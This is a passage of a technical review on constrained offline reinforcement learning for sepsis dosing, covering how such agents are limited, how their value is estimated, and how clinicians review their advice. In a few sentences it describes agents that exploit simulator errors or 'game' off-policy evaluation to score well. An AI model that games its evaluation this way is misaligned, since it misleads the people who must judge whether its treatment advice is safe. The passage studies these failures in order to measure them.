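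### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left every action available and lowered the estimates of unfamiliar ones. Their agent minimizes the average, over the recorded states and actions, of

½ · (Q(s, a) − target)² + α · (log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over all actions b. The squared part is the usual error in Q-learning. The logarithm is close to the highest Q in the state, so the part multiplied by α pushes down whichever actions look best and pushes up the ones that people actually took.

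The effect is easiest to calculate in a simpler version, which pushes down actions in proportion to how often the agent's current policy π picks them. The estimate then settles at

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1)

If the agent always gave a rare dose that appears in 2 of the 120 records, its value would fall by (60 − 1)α = 59α. If it always gave the standard dose, its value would fall by only 0.2α. With α = 0.5, a rare dose that scored 100 by luck drops to 100 − 29.5 = 70.5, which is below the standard dose's 80 − 0.1 = 79.9.

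Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value is no higher than the true value, though estimates for individual actions can still be too high. The more records there are, the smaller α needs to be. They also show that this simpler version finds the same policy as an agent that is penalized for departing from the recorded policy. It therefore resembles the penalty for flagged doses, except that it penalizes actions that are rare in the records rather than actions that are hazardous.

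The method did best on mixed records. On three simulated robots with records from both an expert and a random policy, it scored between 91 and 111 (100 is roughly expert level), and no other method scored above 53 on any of them. On records from a single policy, it was usually close to the best earlier method. That makes sense, because an agent can pick out the good actions in mixed records but has less choice in records from one policy.

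### Limiting states as well as actions

A series of ordinary actions can still lead somewhere unfamiliar. Clinicians might often give a certain dose for four hours but almost never for three days. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore limit the states that a policy reaches as well as its actions. They use the expected-cost framework:

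maximize J_R(π) subject to J_G(π) ≤ d_G and J_C(π) ≤ d_C for each safety cost

The cost G equals 1 when a combination of state and action lies outside the region the records cover, and 0 otherwise. A program called the *guardian* determines which value applies. The other costs represent medical limits. In the sepsis experiment, oxygen saturation had to be at least 92% and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

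Under the main theorem, the policy has a high probability of meeting the safety limits and earning nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem assumes that the guardian is correctly tuned and that records are reasonably dense everywhere inside the covered region, which the researchers call a strong assumption. The argument that capping the average time outside the region gives a high chance of never leaving it is partly heuristic. The experiments also used a simpler guardian than the one in the proof.

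The guarantee can be very loose even if all this holds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 20 steps, the bound's allowance for events after the horizon is about 80 times the largest possible total reward.

The researchers trained their agents on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with a reward that rises as organ failure falls. The rewards in the table come from one training run, and the mortality estimates are averages over five runs.

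| | Reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 73.5 | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 93.3 | 4.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 110.3 | 5.5% |
| CPO with safety costs, no guardian | 7.7 | not available |
| TRPO with guardian, no safety costs | 112.3 | 2.3% |
| CPO with guardian and safety costs | 111.0 | 1.4% |

Unsafe states were also less frequent under the last agent in the table than under clinicians' care. Low oxygen saturation occurred 49.8% less often and low urine output 19.6% less often.

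The guardian made by far the largest difference. Without it, CPO earned less than a tenth as much reward, and its simulated patients ended up in states unlike any in the records. Adding the safety costs reduced the reward little, if at all. Over five runs, the guarded agent with these costs averaged 111.3 and the one without them averaged 111.7, though the agent with the costs earned more in two of the runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the two agents also applied the guardian in different ways.

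The mortality figures are much weaker evidence. They come from a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar patients in the records, and the CPO and TRPO agents had trained in the same simulator. An agent that learned to exploit the simulator's errors would therefore also score well when tested in it. Higher reward also does not reliably indicate better survival, since adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised both the reward and the estimated mortality.

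### Widening the action space later

An agent that can eventually practise doesn't have to stay within the records forever. Swaminathan and Hazra (2026), in *SPAARS*, train a network to compress recorded robot actions into a few numbers and turn those numbers back into actions. At first the agent chooses only the numbers, so everything it does resembles something in the records. This makes exploration easier but limits precision. If the recorded actions cover the best policy, the reward lost by staying in the compressed space is at most

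L · ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the typical error in reconstructing an action and L is how sharply value can change with the action.

The agent then gains access to the full action space. One version shifts control gradually:

executed action = (1 − α) · decoded action + α · unrestricted action

with α rising from 0 to 1. Another version decides state by state. It uses the unrestricted action only if its estimated value is higher by a set margin and several value networks roughly agree about it.

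On a simulated kitchen task, the state-by-state version completed 82.5% of the subtasks, compared with 75% for SUPE, an earlier method that stays in the compressed space. It also reached SUPE's final performance with about a fifth of the practice, but the researchers attribute the faster learning entirely to starting from a trained policy. On a medium-sized maze, it only matched SUPE.

SPAARS, which widens the action space gradually, scored 92.7 on a hopping robot and 102.9 on a walking one, compared with 66.3 and 78.3 for implicit Q-learning, an offline method. SPAARS had 300,000 steps of live practice and implicit Q-learning had none, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the order in which SPAARS widened the action space. Its score on the hopping robot also dipped while control was shifting.

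Swaminathan and Hazra describe the early stage as safe if the demonstrations are safe. They report returns but not the number of safety violations, so their experiments don't test this claim. The later stage needs trial and error, so it can't be used on septic patients.

### A harmful habit

Festor and colleagues found that clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated 54% of the time, so a limit based on the records alone allows the agent to do the same.

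A limit of this kind could even force the agent to withhold treatment. Suppose, for simplicity, that withholding treatment is a single action, which clinicians chose 54% of the time in the records. With τ = 0.3, batch-constrained Q-learning permits a dose only if clinicians chose it more than 0.3 × 54 = 16.2% of the time. If they spread the other 46% of their decisions evenly over three or more doses, none of those doses qualifies, and the agent can only withhold treatment. Adding a hazard rule that forbids withholding would leave it with no permitted action.

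SPIBB handles this case better because it lets the agent replace a common action with another dose wherever that dose has enough records and a higher estimated value. But the untreated patients tended to be less ill, so withholding treatment may look better in the records than it is.

The explicit safety costs in Yan and colleagues' method are meant to address habits like this. Their sepsis agent would still have missed it, because the 13 features describing each patient did not include blood pressure. They also argue that clinicians' individual decisions are generally safe, even if the overall strategy could be better. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 54% figure, although some of the decisions counted in it were probably deliberate and reasonable.

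### A rare but right treatment

Suppose that, in the invented example with the special indication, clinicians gave the maximum dose to only 5% of the indicated patients and nobody else. A policy that gave it to every indicated patient and nobody else would have a task value of 80.

The recorded ratio for the maximum dose is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.3 excludes that dose. Task value falls to 76, the same as under a complete ban. More records of the same kind would not help, because the ratio would stay the same even if they made the dose's benefit clearer.

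A threshold on the number of records, by contrast, is easier to meet in a larger dataset. With 100 indicated patients, only five received the dose, so SPIBB with a threshold of 20 keeps giving it to 5% of them, and task value is 76.2. With 1,000 indicated patients, 50 received it, so SPIBB can give it to all of them. Task value then rises to 80 if the estimates reflect the true survival rates.

Whether conservative Q-learning recommends the dose depends on α, the weight on its penalty. In the simpler version, an agent that treats all indicated patients alike receives a penalty of 19α for giving the dose and about 0.05α for withholding it. Giving the dose is worth 40 points more before the penalty, so the agent gives it if α is below about 2.1. Lowering α as the records grew could recover the treatment, but the agent would withhold it permanently if α stayed large.

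If clinicians had never given these patients the maximum dose, only a clinical trial could show that it works. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may block treatments beyond current practice.

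## What "no loss of performance" means and how it is measured

Festor and colleagues wrote that the usual trade-off between safety and performance was "not really apparent" in the retrained AI Clinician. They gave estimated values of 99.5 before retraining and 90 after, but these come from different reward functions and from records of patients whom neither agent treated. A fair test would compare what the agent can achieve with and without the limit, using the same reward function.

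### The cost of restriction

Let J* be the task value of the best policy when every action is available, and J_P the task value of the best policy under a limit. Then

cost of restriction = J* − J_P

Any policy that meets the limit is also available without it, so J_P cannot exceed J* and the performance loss is never negative. If some optimal policy meets the limit, J_P equals J* and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero, the best policy under the limit achieves J*, so it is optimal. The proof assumes only that some policy meets the limit and that there is a best policy among those that do, so it covers masks, caps and limits based on records. A penalty does not rule out any policy, but the same reasoning applies to the task value of whichever policy the penalised agent prefers.

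An optimal policy has to meet the limit only in the states it can reach. A mask could remove the best dose in hundreds of states without reducing performance if an optimal policy never brings a patient to any of them.

We can also work out where a loss arises. Let V*(s) and Q*(s, a) be the values when the agent acts without a limit afterwards. Let a_P(s) be the action that the best policy under the limit takes in state s, and x(s) the expected discounted number of times that this policy visits s. Then

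J* − J_P = Σ x(s) · [V*(s) − Q*(s, a_P(s))]

The proof uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping. At step t the agent gives up V*(s_t) − r_t − γV*(s_{t+1}). In the discounted sum of these amounts, every V* after the first cancels, which leaves V*(s₀) minus the total discounted reward. On average, r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}) equals Q*(s_t, a_t), so each step contributes one bracket, V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t). No bracket is negative, because V*(s) is the highest Q* value in state s.

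With one decision per patient, the term in brackets is the difference in value between the best action and the best permitted one. Forbidding the maximum dose in the invented example therefore reduces performance by 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 points.

When an agent makes several decisions in sequence, a mask can cause a loss at a decision where it removed no actions. In the earlier masking example, the best agent under the mask avoids the dose that leads to the masked action. It loses 20 points, all at the first decision, where the mask removed nothing.

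The sum also shows why a low hazard rate is a poor guide to the loss of performance. An agent with 14 decisions per patient and a hazard rate of 2% takes about 0.28 flagged actions per patient. If the best alternative is 2 points worse each time, removing those actions lowers performance by roughly 0.6 points. If it is 40 points worse, the loss is about 11 points.

### Why a restricted agent can score higher

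The cost of restriction compares the best possible policies, but experiments compare trained agents, which usually fall short of the best. If D is the unrestricted agent's shortfall and D_P is the restricted agent's shortfall from the best policy under the limit, then

unrestricted score − restricted score = cost of restriction + D_P − D

The restricted agent scores higher whenever it gains more from better learning than it loses from having fewer actions. This happened on the quadrotor, where most of the unrestricted agents had never learned to hover. It also happened in the example with ten rarely tried doses, where limiting the agent to the standard dose caused no such loss and raised its value from about 40 to 80.

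Equal scores can hide a loss caused by limiting an agent's actions. If the limit lowers the score by 5.8 points but raises it by 5.8 through better learning, the restricted and unrestricted agents score the same. With more records or longer training, the unrestricted agent would score higher. A finding of "no loss" on a small dataset may therefore not hold on a larger one.

### Four measures that studies confuse

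Researchers report at least four different quantities as performance. Task value counts only the original reward. Penalised value also subtracts the safety penalties, so it depends on how large the designer made them. Learning speed is the amount of training an agent needs to reach a given score. In the game Craftax, masks helped most with learning speed. The fourth quantity is an estimate of task value or penalised value from records, which researchers can use when nobody has run the policy.

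Penalised value is especially troublesome because it can be used in two ways. In the invented example, the original agent gives every patient the maximum dose, and an agent retrained with a penalty of 30 gives it only to patients with the special indication.

| Reward used for scoring | Original agent | Retrained agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward for both | 81.8 | 80 | −1.8 |
| Each agent's own training reward | 81.8 | 77 | −4.8 |
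| Penalised reward for both | 51.8 | 77 | +25.2 |

Only the comparison in the first row measures the loss in survival. Festor and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, which exaggerates the loss. A study that made the third kind could report a large improvement for an agent even if more patients die under it.

### Importance weighting

For a policy that nobody has carried out, all of these values have to come from records. The commonest method in sepsis research is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of patient n as a product over all of that patient's decisions:

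w_n = Π π_e(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

Here π_e is the policy under evaluation and π_b is the clinicians' policy. If R_n is the patient's total reward and there are N patients, the estimate is

V = (1/N) · Σ w_n · R_n

Suppose clinicians gave the maximum dose to a fifth of patients regardless of condition, and the new policy gives it to everyone. A patient who received the dose gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and a patient who did not gets zero. If two of ten patients received it and both survived, the estimate is (5 × 100 + 5 × 100)/10 = 100. If three had received it and survived, the estimate would be 150, although no policy can score above 100. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 100 in both cases. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias.

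The longer treatment lasts, the less often clinicians' decisions match the policy throughout. If clinicians choose the recommended dose 70% of the time, they follow the policy at all 13 decisions for only about 1% of patients (0.7¹³). Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy like the AI Clinician's on 3,855 patients and found that on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

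With 25 patients and a true survival rate of 80%, the standard error of the estimated survival rate is 8 percentage points, or 16 points of value, so a loss of 5.8 points would be undetectable. Some of the error cancels when researchers compare two policies that mostly agree, but then few patients provide any information about the difference.

Researchers can avoid zero weights by evaluating a slightly randomised policy. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) evaluated a policy that takes the recommended action 90% of the time and imitates the clinicians otherwise. Each time the clinicians' action differs from the recommendation, the patient's weight is multiplied by 0.1. If clinicians choose the recommended action half the time, each match multiplies the weight by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so a patient with one mismatch has a nineteenth of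 the weight they would have had with none.

To check how many patients really contribute, Sun and Tang calculate the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ w_n)² / Σ w_n²

Five patients with weights of 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as 400/260, or about 1.5 patients.

### Which patients match the policy

Jeter and colleagues noticed that in the AI Clinician's original evaluation, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 models the developers built. Only patients who received neither drug match such a policy, and they tend to be less ill.

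Komorowski and colleagues agreed that this explains the result for the zero-drug policy. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. That is a good answer to the objection that the agent scored well by withholding drugs, but it does not show whether the patients whose doctors happened to agree with the agent were typical in other ways.

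Jeter and colleagues also suggested that the agent could learn to "game the system" by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases. This overstates the problem, because the AI Clinician learned by policy iteration on a model of patients, and importance weights were used only afterwards. But the weights did affect which of 500 models was chosen, and choosing by estimated value favours a model whose estimate is too high by chance. The developers reduced this risk by comparing lower confidence bounds.

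Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, found that the ranking of policies depended on the estimator. The learned policy looked better than the clinicians' treatment when the estimator combined importance weights with a model of the patients. With weights alone, that advantage disappeared and never treating anybody looked best. The unweighted estimates were useless because many were orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

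The learned policies were also unstable. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 clusters and changed only the random starting point of the clustering, the new policies agreed with the original one on just 26% of treatment choices. A researcher who compares one restricted agent with one unrestricted agent could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the restriction.

Other studies avoid importance weights by plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose that patients received. Mortality is usually lowest where the difference is zero, but this U-shaped curve appears whether or not the recommendations are good, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Gottesman and colleagues got the same curve from a policy that picked doses at random and from one that never treated.

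Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, ask readers to check whether the agent had all the information that doctors used, how many patients effectively support the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended. They expect learning from records to be most reliable for refining current practice. Keeping an agent close to clinicians' choices therefore makes the policy's value easier to estimate, whether or not it changes that value, because more patients received treatment that matches the policy.

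### Simulated stays that ended too soon

A developer can also estimate a policy's value without matching records, by using a model of how patients change. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, used its model to simulate what would happen to real patients under its policy, and compared the simulations with the medical notes.

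One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors, and earlier scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The agent recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor. Clinicians had chosen that treatment only 6 times out of 632 for patients in her state, and all six patients survived. Among patients given the most common treatment, almost no fluid and no vasopressor, 148 survived and 13 died. If both treatments had the same 92% chance of survival, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

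This pattern was common. In the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended action, they had taken it an average of 6.4 times, compared with 154.5 for the usual action. These states account for 26% of the transitions in the training data. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the agent recommended one in 87.

A second patient died of lung cancer and pneumonia after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. He survived in all five simulations, two of which ended after four hours.

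Ji and colleagues traced the short stays to how the developers prepared the data. Each record stops after at most 20 steps, even if the patient is still in intensive care, and the code then attaches the patient's 90-day outcome as though the stay had ended. The model therefore learns that a critically ill patient may leave intensive care at any moment. Under the learned policy, 52.8% of the simulated stays that the patient survived ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

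Komorowski and colleagues had tested their model by simulating 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%, and an average length of 14.51 steps, against 14.42. Ji and colleagues point out that the simulated stays included far too many short ones, which the average length does not show. Errors of this kind could also distort estimates of how much a limit reduces performance. If the model wrongly predicts that a high vasopressor dose leads to discharge, forbidding the dose will appear to increase mortality even if it would reduce it.

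### Time steps

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when the researchers used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour during training, but the pattern changed when they trained that estimate along with the agent. Shorter steps also mean more decisions per patient, and so more ratios to multiply. Sun and Tang capped the weights to keep the estimates usable, but had no true values to check the estimates against.

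Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) had true values in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* because they worked with 30 simulated patients who needed insulin for type 1 diabetes. Decisions took place at irregular times, as they do in hospitals. They trained agents on the original records and on versions averaged into two-hour or four-hour intervals, then let every agent treat the simulated patients.

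All the agents trained on four-hour data did worse than the policy that had produced the records, and some did up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original data. Returns predicted from the averaged records were 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the agents achieved, whereas predictions from the original records were fairly accurate.

Part of the reason is that averaging can reverse cause and effect. In real intensive-care records, doctors often raised insulin shortly after a high glucose reading. When both events fell in the same interval, the prepared data could make the reading look like a result of the change in insulin. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs. An agent and an evaluation built from the same distorted records share the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is right. The size of the effect may differ in sepsis, since these simulated patients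 were simpler than real ones and the time between decisions was random.

### Rewards that reflect how ill the patient was

Frost and colleagues made their predictions with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns the value of a fixed policy π by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

This method uses the action the policy would choose in the next state, rather than the action with the highest estimate, so it spreads chance overestimates less than ordinary Q-learning does. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared it with taking a policy's value directly from the agent's own Q estimates, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Over about 450 training runs, the direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as this method's. Importance weighting was unusable even with only two decisions per patient, because the effective sample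 size was 0.21% of the number of patients.

Estimates from fitted Q-evaluation can still reflect how ill patients were rather than the effect of treatment. Rhee's reward came mainly from a seven-level disability score three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on the patient's condition at admission. With one version of the reward, the agent appeared to improve on doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict outcomes from information recorded before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The improvement fell to 0.0025, which was not statistically significant.

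That comparison is imperfect because the second reward also left out a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. A test with one-year outcomes is easier to interpret because the final rewards differed only in whether Rhee subtracted the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome. Both numbers are fixed before treatment begins, so switching between them cannot change which policy is truly best or by how much. The estimated improvement still fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004, so most of the original figure must have come from estimation errors, including differences between the two trained agents.

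The same check would be useful for a restricted agent. If subtracting each patient's predicted outcome changes the estimated performance loss from limiting the agent's actions, the estimate is unreliable.

### Whether 99.5 is a credible value

Komorowski and colleagues give the possible range of returns in their model as −100 to +100. A value of 99.5 is very close to the top, and discounting makes it harder still to believe. Gottesman and colleagues use a rough formula for a group with mortality m and an average stay of T steps:

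V ≈ γᵀ · [100(1 − m) − 100m]

In their own study, which used a discount factor of 0.95 and 13 steps, a value of about 50 already meant that nobody died. Their model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, which would require zero mortality and much shorter stays.

The 2022 estimate of 99.5 is not credible with or without discounting. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, a policy that saved every patient would score about 87 over 14 steps. To reach 99.5, every patient would have to survive and the average stay would have to last about half a step, or two hours. Without discounting, 99.5 would mean one death in 400 patients, whereas Komorowski and colleagues reported an actual mortality of 22.5% in their data.

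Festor and colleagues obtained the interquartile range, 99.5 to 99.5, by resampling the same records 2,000 times. If nearly all the patients who match a policy survived, almost every sample will give the same high value, however unusual those patients were. The narrow range therefore doesn't make the figure more precise in any useful sense.

A convincing claim of "no loss" would need an upper limit on the loss. Before seeing the results, the researchers would choose the largest loss they could accept. They would then score both agents with the original reward and show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes any larger loss. A one-point margin would correspond to half a percentage point of survival, before discounting. Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence, especially when a few dozen patients account for most of the weight in the estimate.

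### ICU-Sepsis and the doses nobody recorded

Researchers can calculate the exact value of any policy on a benchmark, but that may not avoid these problems if the effects of some actions are invented. ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark that Gross used with a model checker, has 713 patient states, not counting end states, and 25 actions in each. Its creators estimated the effect of an action in a state only if it appeared there more than 20 times. This covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations, or about three actions per state, and they had to invent the effects of the rest.

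By default, ICU-Sepsis treats an unsupported action as the average of the supported actions in the same state. Its software also offers a *terminate rule*, under which any unsupported action leads to death. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) showed that the choice of rule can greatly change a policy's survival probability. A policy that picks doses at random has a survival probability of 0.780 under the averaging rule and 0.008 under the terminate rule. The clinicians' policy falls from 0.782 to 0.416.

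The researchers calculated the range of values that the supported actions allow. Let p be the probability that a policy takes at least one unsupported action during a stay. The records determine everything up to that first unsupported action, and afterwards the patient's chance of survival must lie between 0 and 1. The policy's true value in the benchmark therefore lies between

J_term and J_term + p

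where J_term is its value under the terminate rule. This range needs no assumption about the missing effects. If unsupported actions have *no hidden benefit*, meaning that they are no better than the average of the supported ones, the value under the averaging rule is a tighter upper limit.

The table includes two versions of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). The masked version can choose only supported actions.

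| Policy | Terminate rule | Averaging rule | Upper limit with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with supported actions only | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, masked | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unmasked | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy is certain to beat another if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. Masked BCQ beats the unmasked version if unsupported actions have no hidden benefit, since 0.803 exceeds 0.802. Without that assumption, the unmasked version could have a value as high as 0.838, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the mask helped or hurt. No policy in the study is certain to beat the clinicians, or even the random policy, because the rarely recorded actions that both take might be excellent.

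Alif and colleagues also compared 50 policies from 20 learning methods on each of 50 datasets. Among the pairs in which at least one policy might take an unsupported action, 6.6% had a certain winner without the added assumption and 46.3% had one with it. But half of the results that depended on the assumption would no longer be certain if the losing policy's unsupported actions had just 9% of their largest possible hidden benefit.

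### A cost of zero by construction

Restricting an agent to supported actions does not lower the best achievable performance on ICU-Sepsis, whatever those actions do to real patients. Under the averaging rule, an unsupported action is a mixture of supported ones and can't be better than the best of them. Under the terminate rule, an unsupported action kills the patient. Some optimal policy therefore uses only supported actions, and the highest possible survival, which Gross found to be 0.8751, is the same with or without the restriction. The lowest figure, 0.633, depends on the averaging rule, since even a random policy falls far below it under the terminate rule.

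To measure how much the limit reduces performance, Alif and colleagues used a sepsis simulator whose rules they knew completely. The available treatments are antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors, and the reward is +1 for discharge and −1 for death. They generated records from different simulated physicians, determined which actions those records supported, and compared the best unrestricted policy with the best policy that used only supported actions.

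| Simulated physician | True cost of restriction |
|---|---|
| Usually chose the best treatment | 0.000 |
| Rarely gave vasopressors | 0.117 |
| Rarely gave antibiotics | 0.499 |

The best unrestricted policy was worth 0.437, and the limit reduced the value by more than that when physicians had avoided antibiotics. An ICU-Sepsis-style benchmark built from any of these records would show no loss. Restricting the agent to recorded treatments sacrifices little performance where clinicians already use the best treatments but can sacrifice a great deal where they do not, and it is impossible to tell from the records alone which is the case.

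The researchers checked their method in the same simulator. When they used the true effects of supported actions, none of the 152,237 comparisons that the method declared certain was wrong. The error rate was 10.6% when they estimated those effects from records, as any real benchmark must. Hiding whether patients had diabetes, which the simulated physician knew, raised it to 43.7%.

Alif and colleagues recommend that studies report an interval for every policy and the probability that the policy takes an unsupported action. Studies should separate the comparisons that hold without the added assumption from those that need it, and state how much hidden benefit would overturn the latter. Benchmark creators should release the list of supported actions and, where data agreements allow, the number of records behind each one.

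They also ask researchers to account separately for errors in the estimated effects of supported actions, which is harder. With 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, intervals with a strict 95% guarantee spanned 94% of the simulator's possible range of values, and no comparison between policies had a certain winner.

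## What limits add when a clinician reviews each recommendation

The AI Clinician only advises, so a hazardous recommendation harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it. The comparisons so far have mostly been made as if the patient receives the dose the agent chooses. If clinicians reliably caught bad doses, limiting the agent would risk lowering its performance without improving safety.

A clinician may also know things that the agent's state leaves out. In the invented dosing example, if the records omit the special indication, no mask or penalty can single out the patients who have it. But if the unrestricted agent recommends the maximum dose for everyone, a clinician who knows about a patient's brain injury can accept the dose for that patient and refuse it for the rest. Task value is then 80, compared with 76 under a complete ban.

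This argument assumes that the clinician notices every bad dose and is willing to overrule the agent. A limit applies in the same way to every decision, however busy the ward is. Its value therefore depends on how often reviewers miss hazards and which ones they miss.

### The simulated ward

The 2025 simulation study by Festor and colleagues tested this directly for sepsis. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen and could then revise the doses. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, for 228 trials in all.

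Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have refused. The study's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%. The fair comparison is 83% with 29%, because both figures leave out requests for help, which physicians made in 36% of the safe trials.

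Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). In one unsafe trial per physician, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave way and allowed an unsafe recommendation they had meant to stop.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen in unsafe trials and 704 in safe ones. The screen also showed four explanations of the recommendation, such as the predicted change in mortality and the patient features that mattered most. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe trials and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to detect reliably with 19 people. Physicians did not look back at the chart or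 monitor more after an unsafe recommendation, and their ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match how much they had looked at it. The physicians probably recognised most of the unsafe doses from the numbers alone.

That was easier than it would be in practice, because the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the stopping rate. The physicians also had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the tool had done well on past records but had never been tested prospectively, which was likely to make them suspicious of it. The physicians had to commit to their own dose before being asked directly whether to stop the machine. But doctors on a real ward can re-examine the patient and consult several colleagues, which might help them catch more unsafe doses.

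### Less obvious mistakes

Reviewers have done worse in studies where the bad advice was more plausible. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, read short written cases with diagnoses and recommendations from a language model. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

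Wrong recommendations mislead experienced clinicians too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.

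Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. Those who received wrong advice in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice was error-free. None of these studies concerned drug doses, so their error rates don't carry over to sepsis, but they suggest that 83% is favourable.

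Hiding bad advice can lead clinicians to undertreat. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. Treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when the clinicians saw wrong predictions. Replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw the message left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. If a sepsis system blocked a flagged dose and showed nothing in its place, doctors might undertreat in the same way, and untreated low blood pressure is already the most common of the four hazards.

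A hazard rule could warn the clinician about a dose instead of removing it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a similar approach. Physicians who saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings came from three other language models, and the trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear how well warnings from a written rule would work.

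### Multiplying the two failure rates

A simple estimate of how many hazardous doses get past both the limit and the reviewer is

doses that reach patients = recommendations × hazard rate × share the reviewer misses

Festor and colleagues reported that retraining lowered the AI Clinician's hazard rate from 2.04% to 1.92%. If reviewers miss 17% of flagged doses, about 347 flagged doses per 100,000 recommendations reach patients with the original agent and about 327 with the retrained one. Retraining prevents 117 flagged recommendations but keeps only about 20 flagged doses from reaching patients, because reviewers would have stopped most of the 117 anyway.

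The reviewers would also stop 29% of the unflagged recommendations. That is about 28,400, or 17 for every flagged one they stop. Each time, the patient gets the dose the doctor would have chosen without the agent, so if the agent's advice is good, these stops could remove most of its benefit.

The multiplication is valid only if reviewers miss the hazards that remain after the limit is applied at the same rate as they missed hazards in the simulation. Suppose 80 of every 100 hazardous recommendations are obvious and 20 are subtle, and reviewers stop 95% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones. They then stop 83% overall, as in the simulation.

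| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous recommendations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
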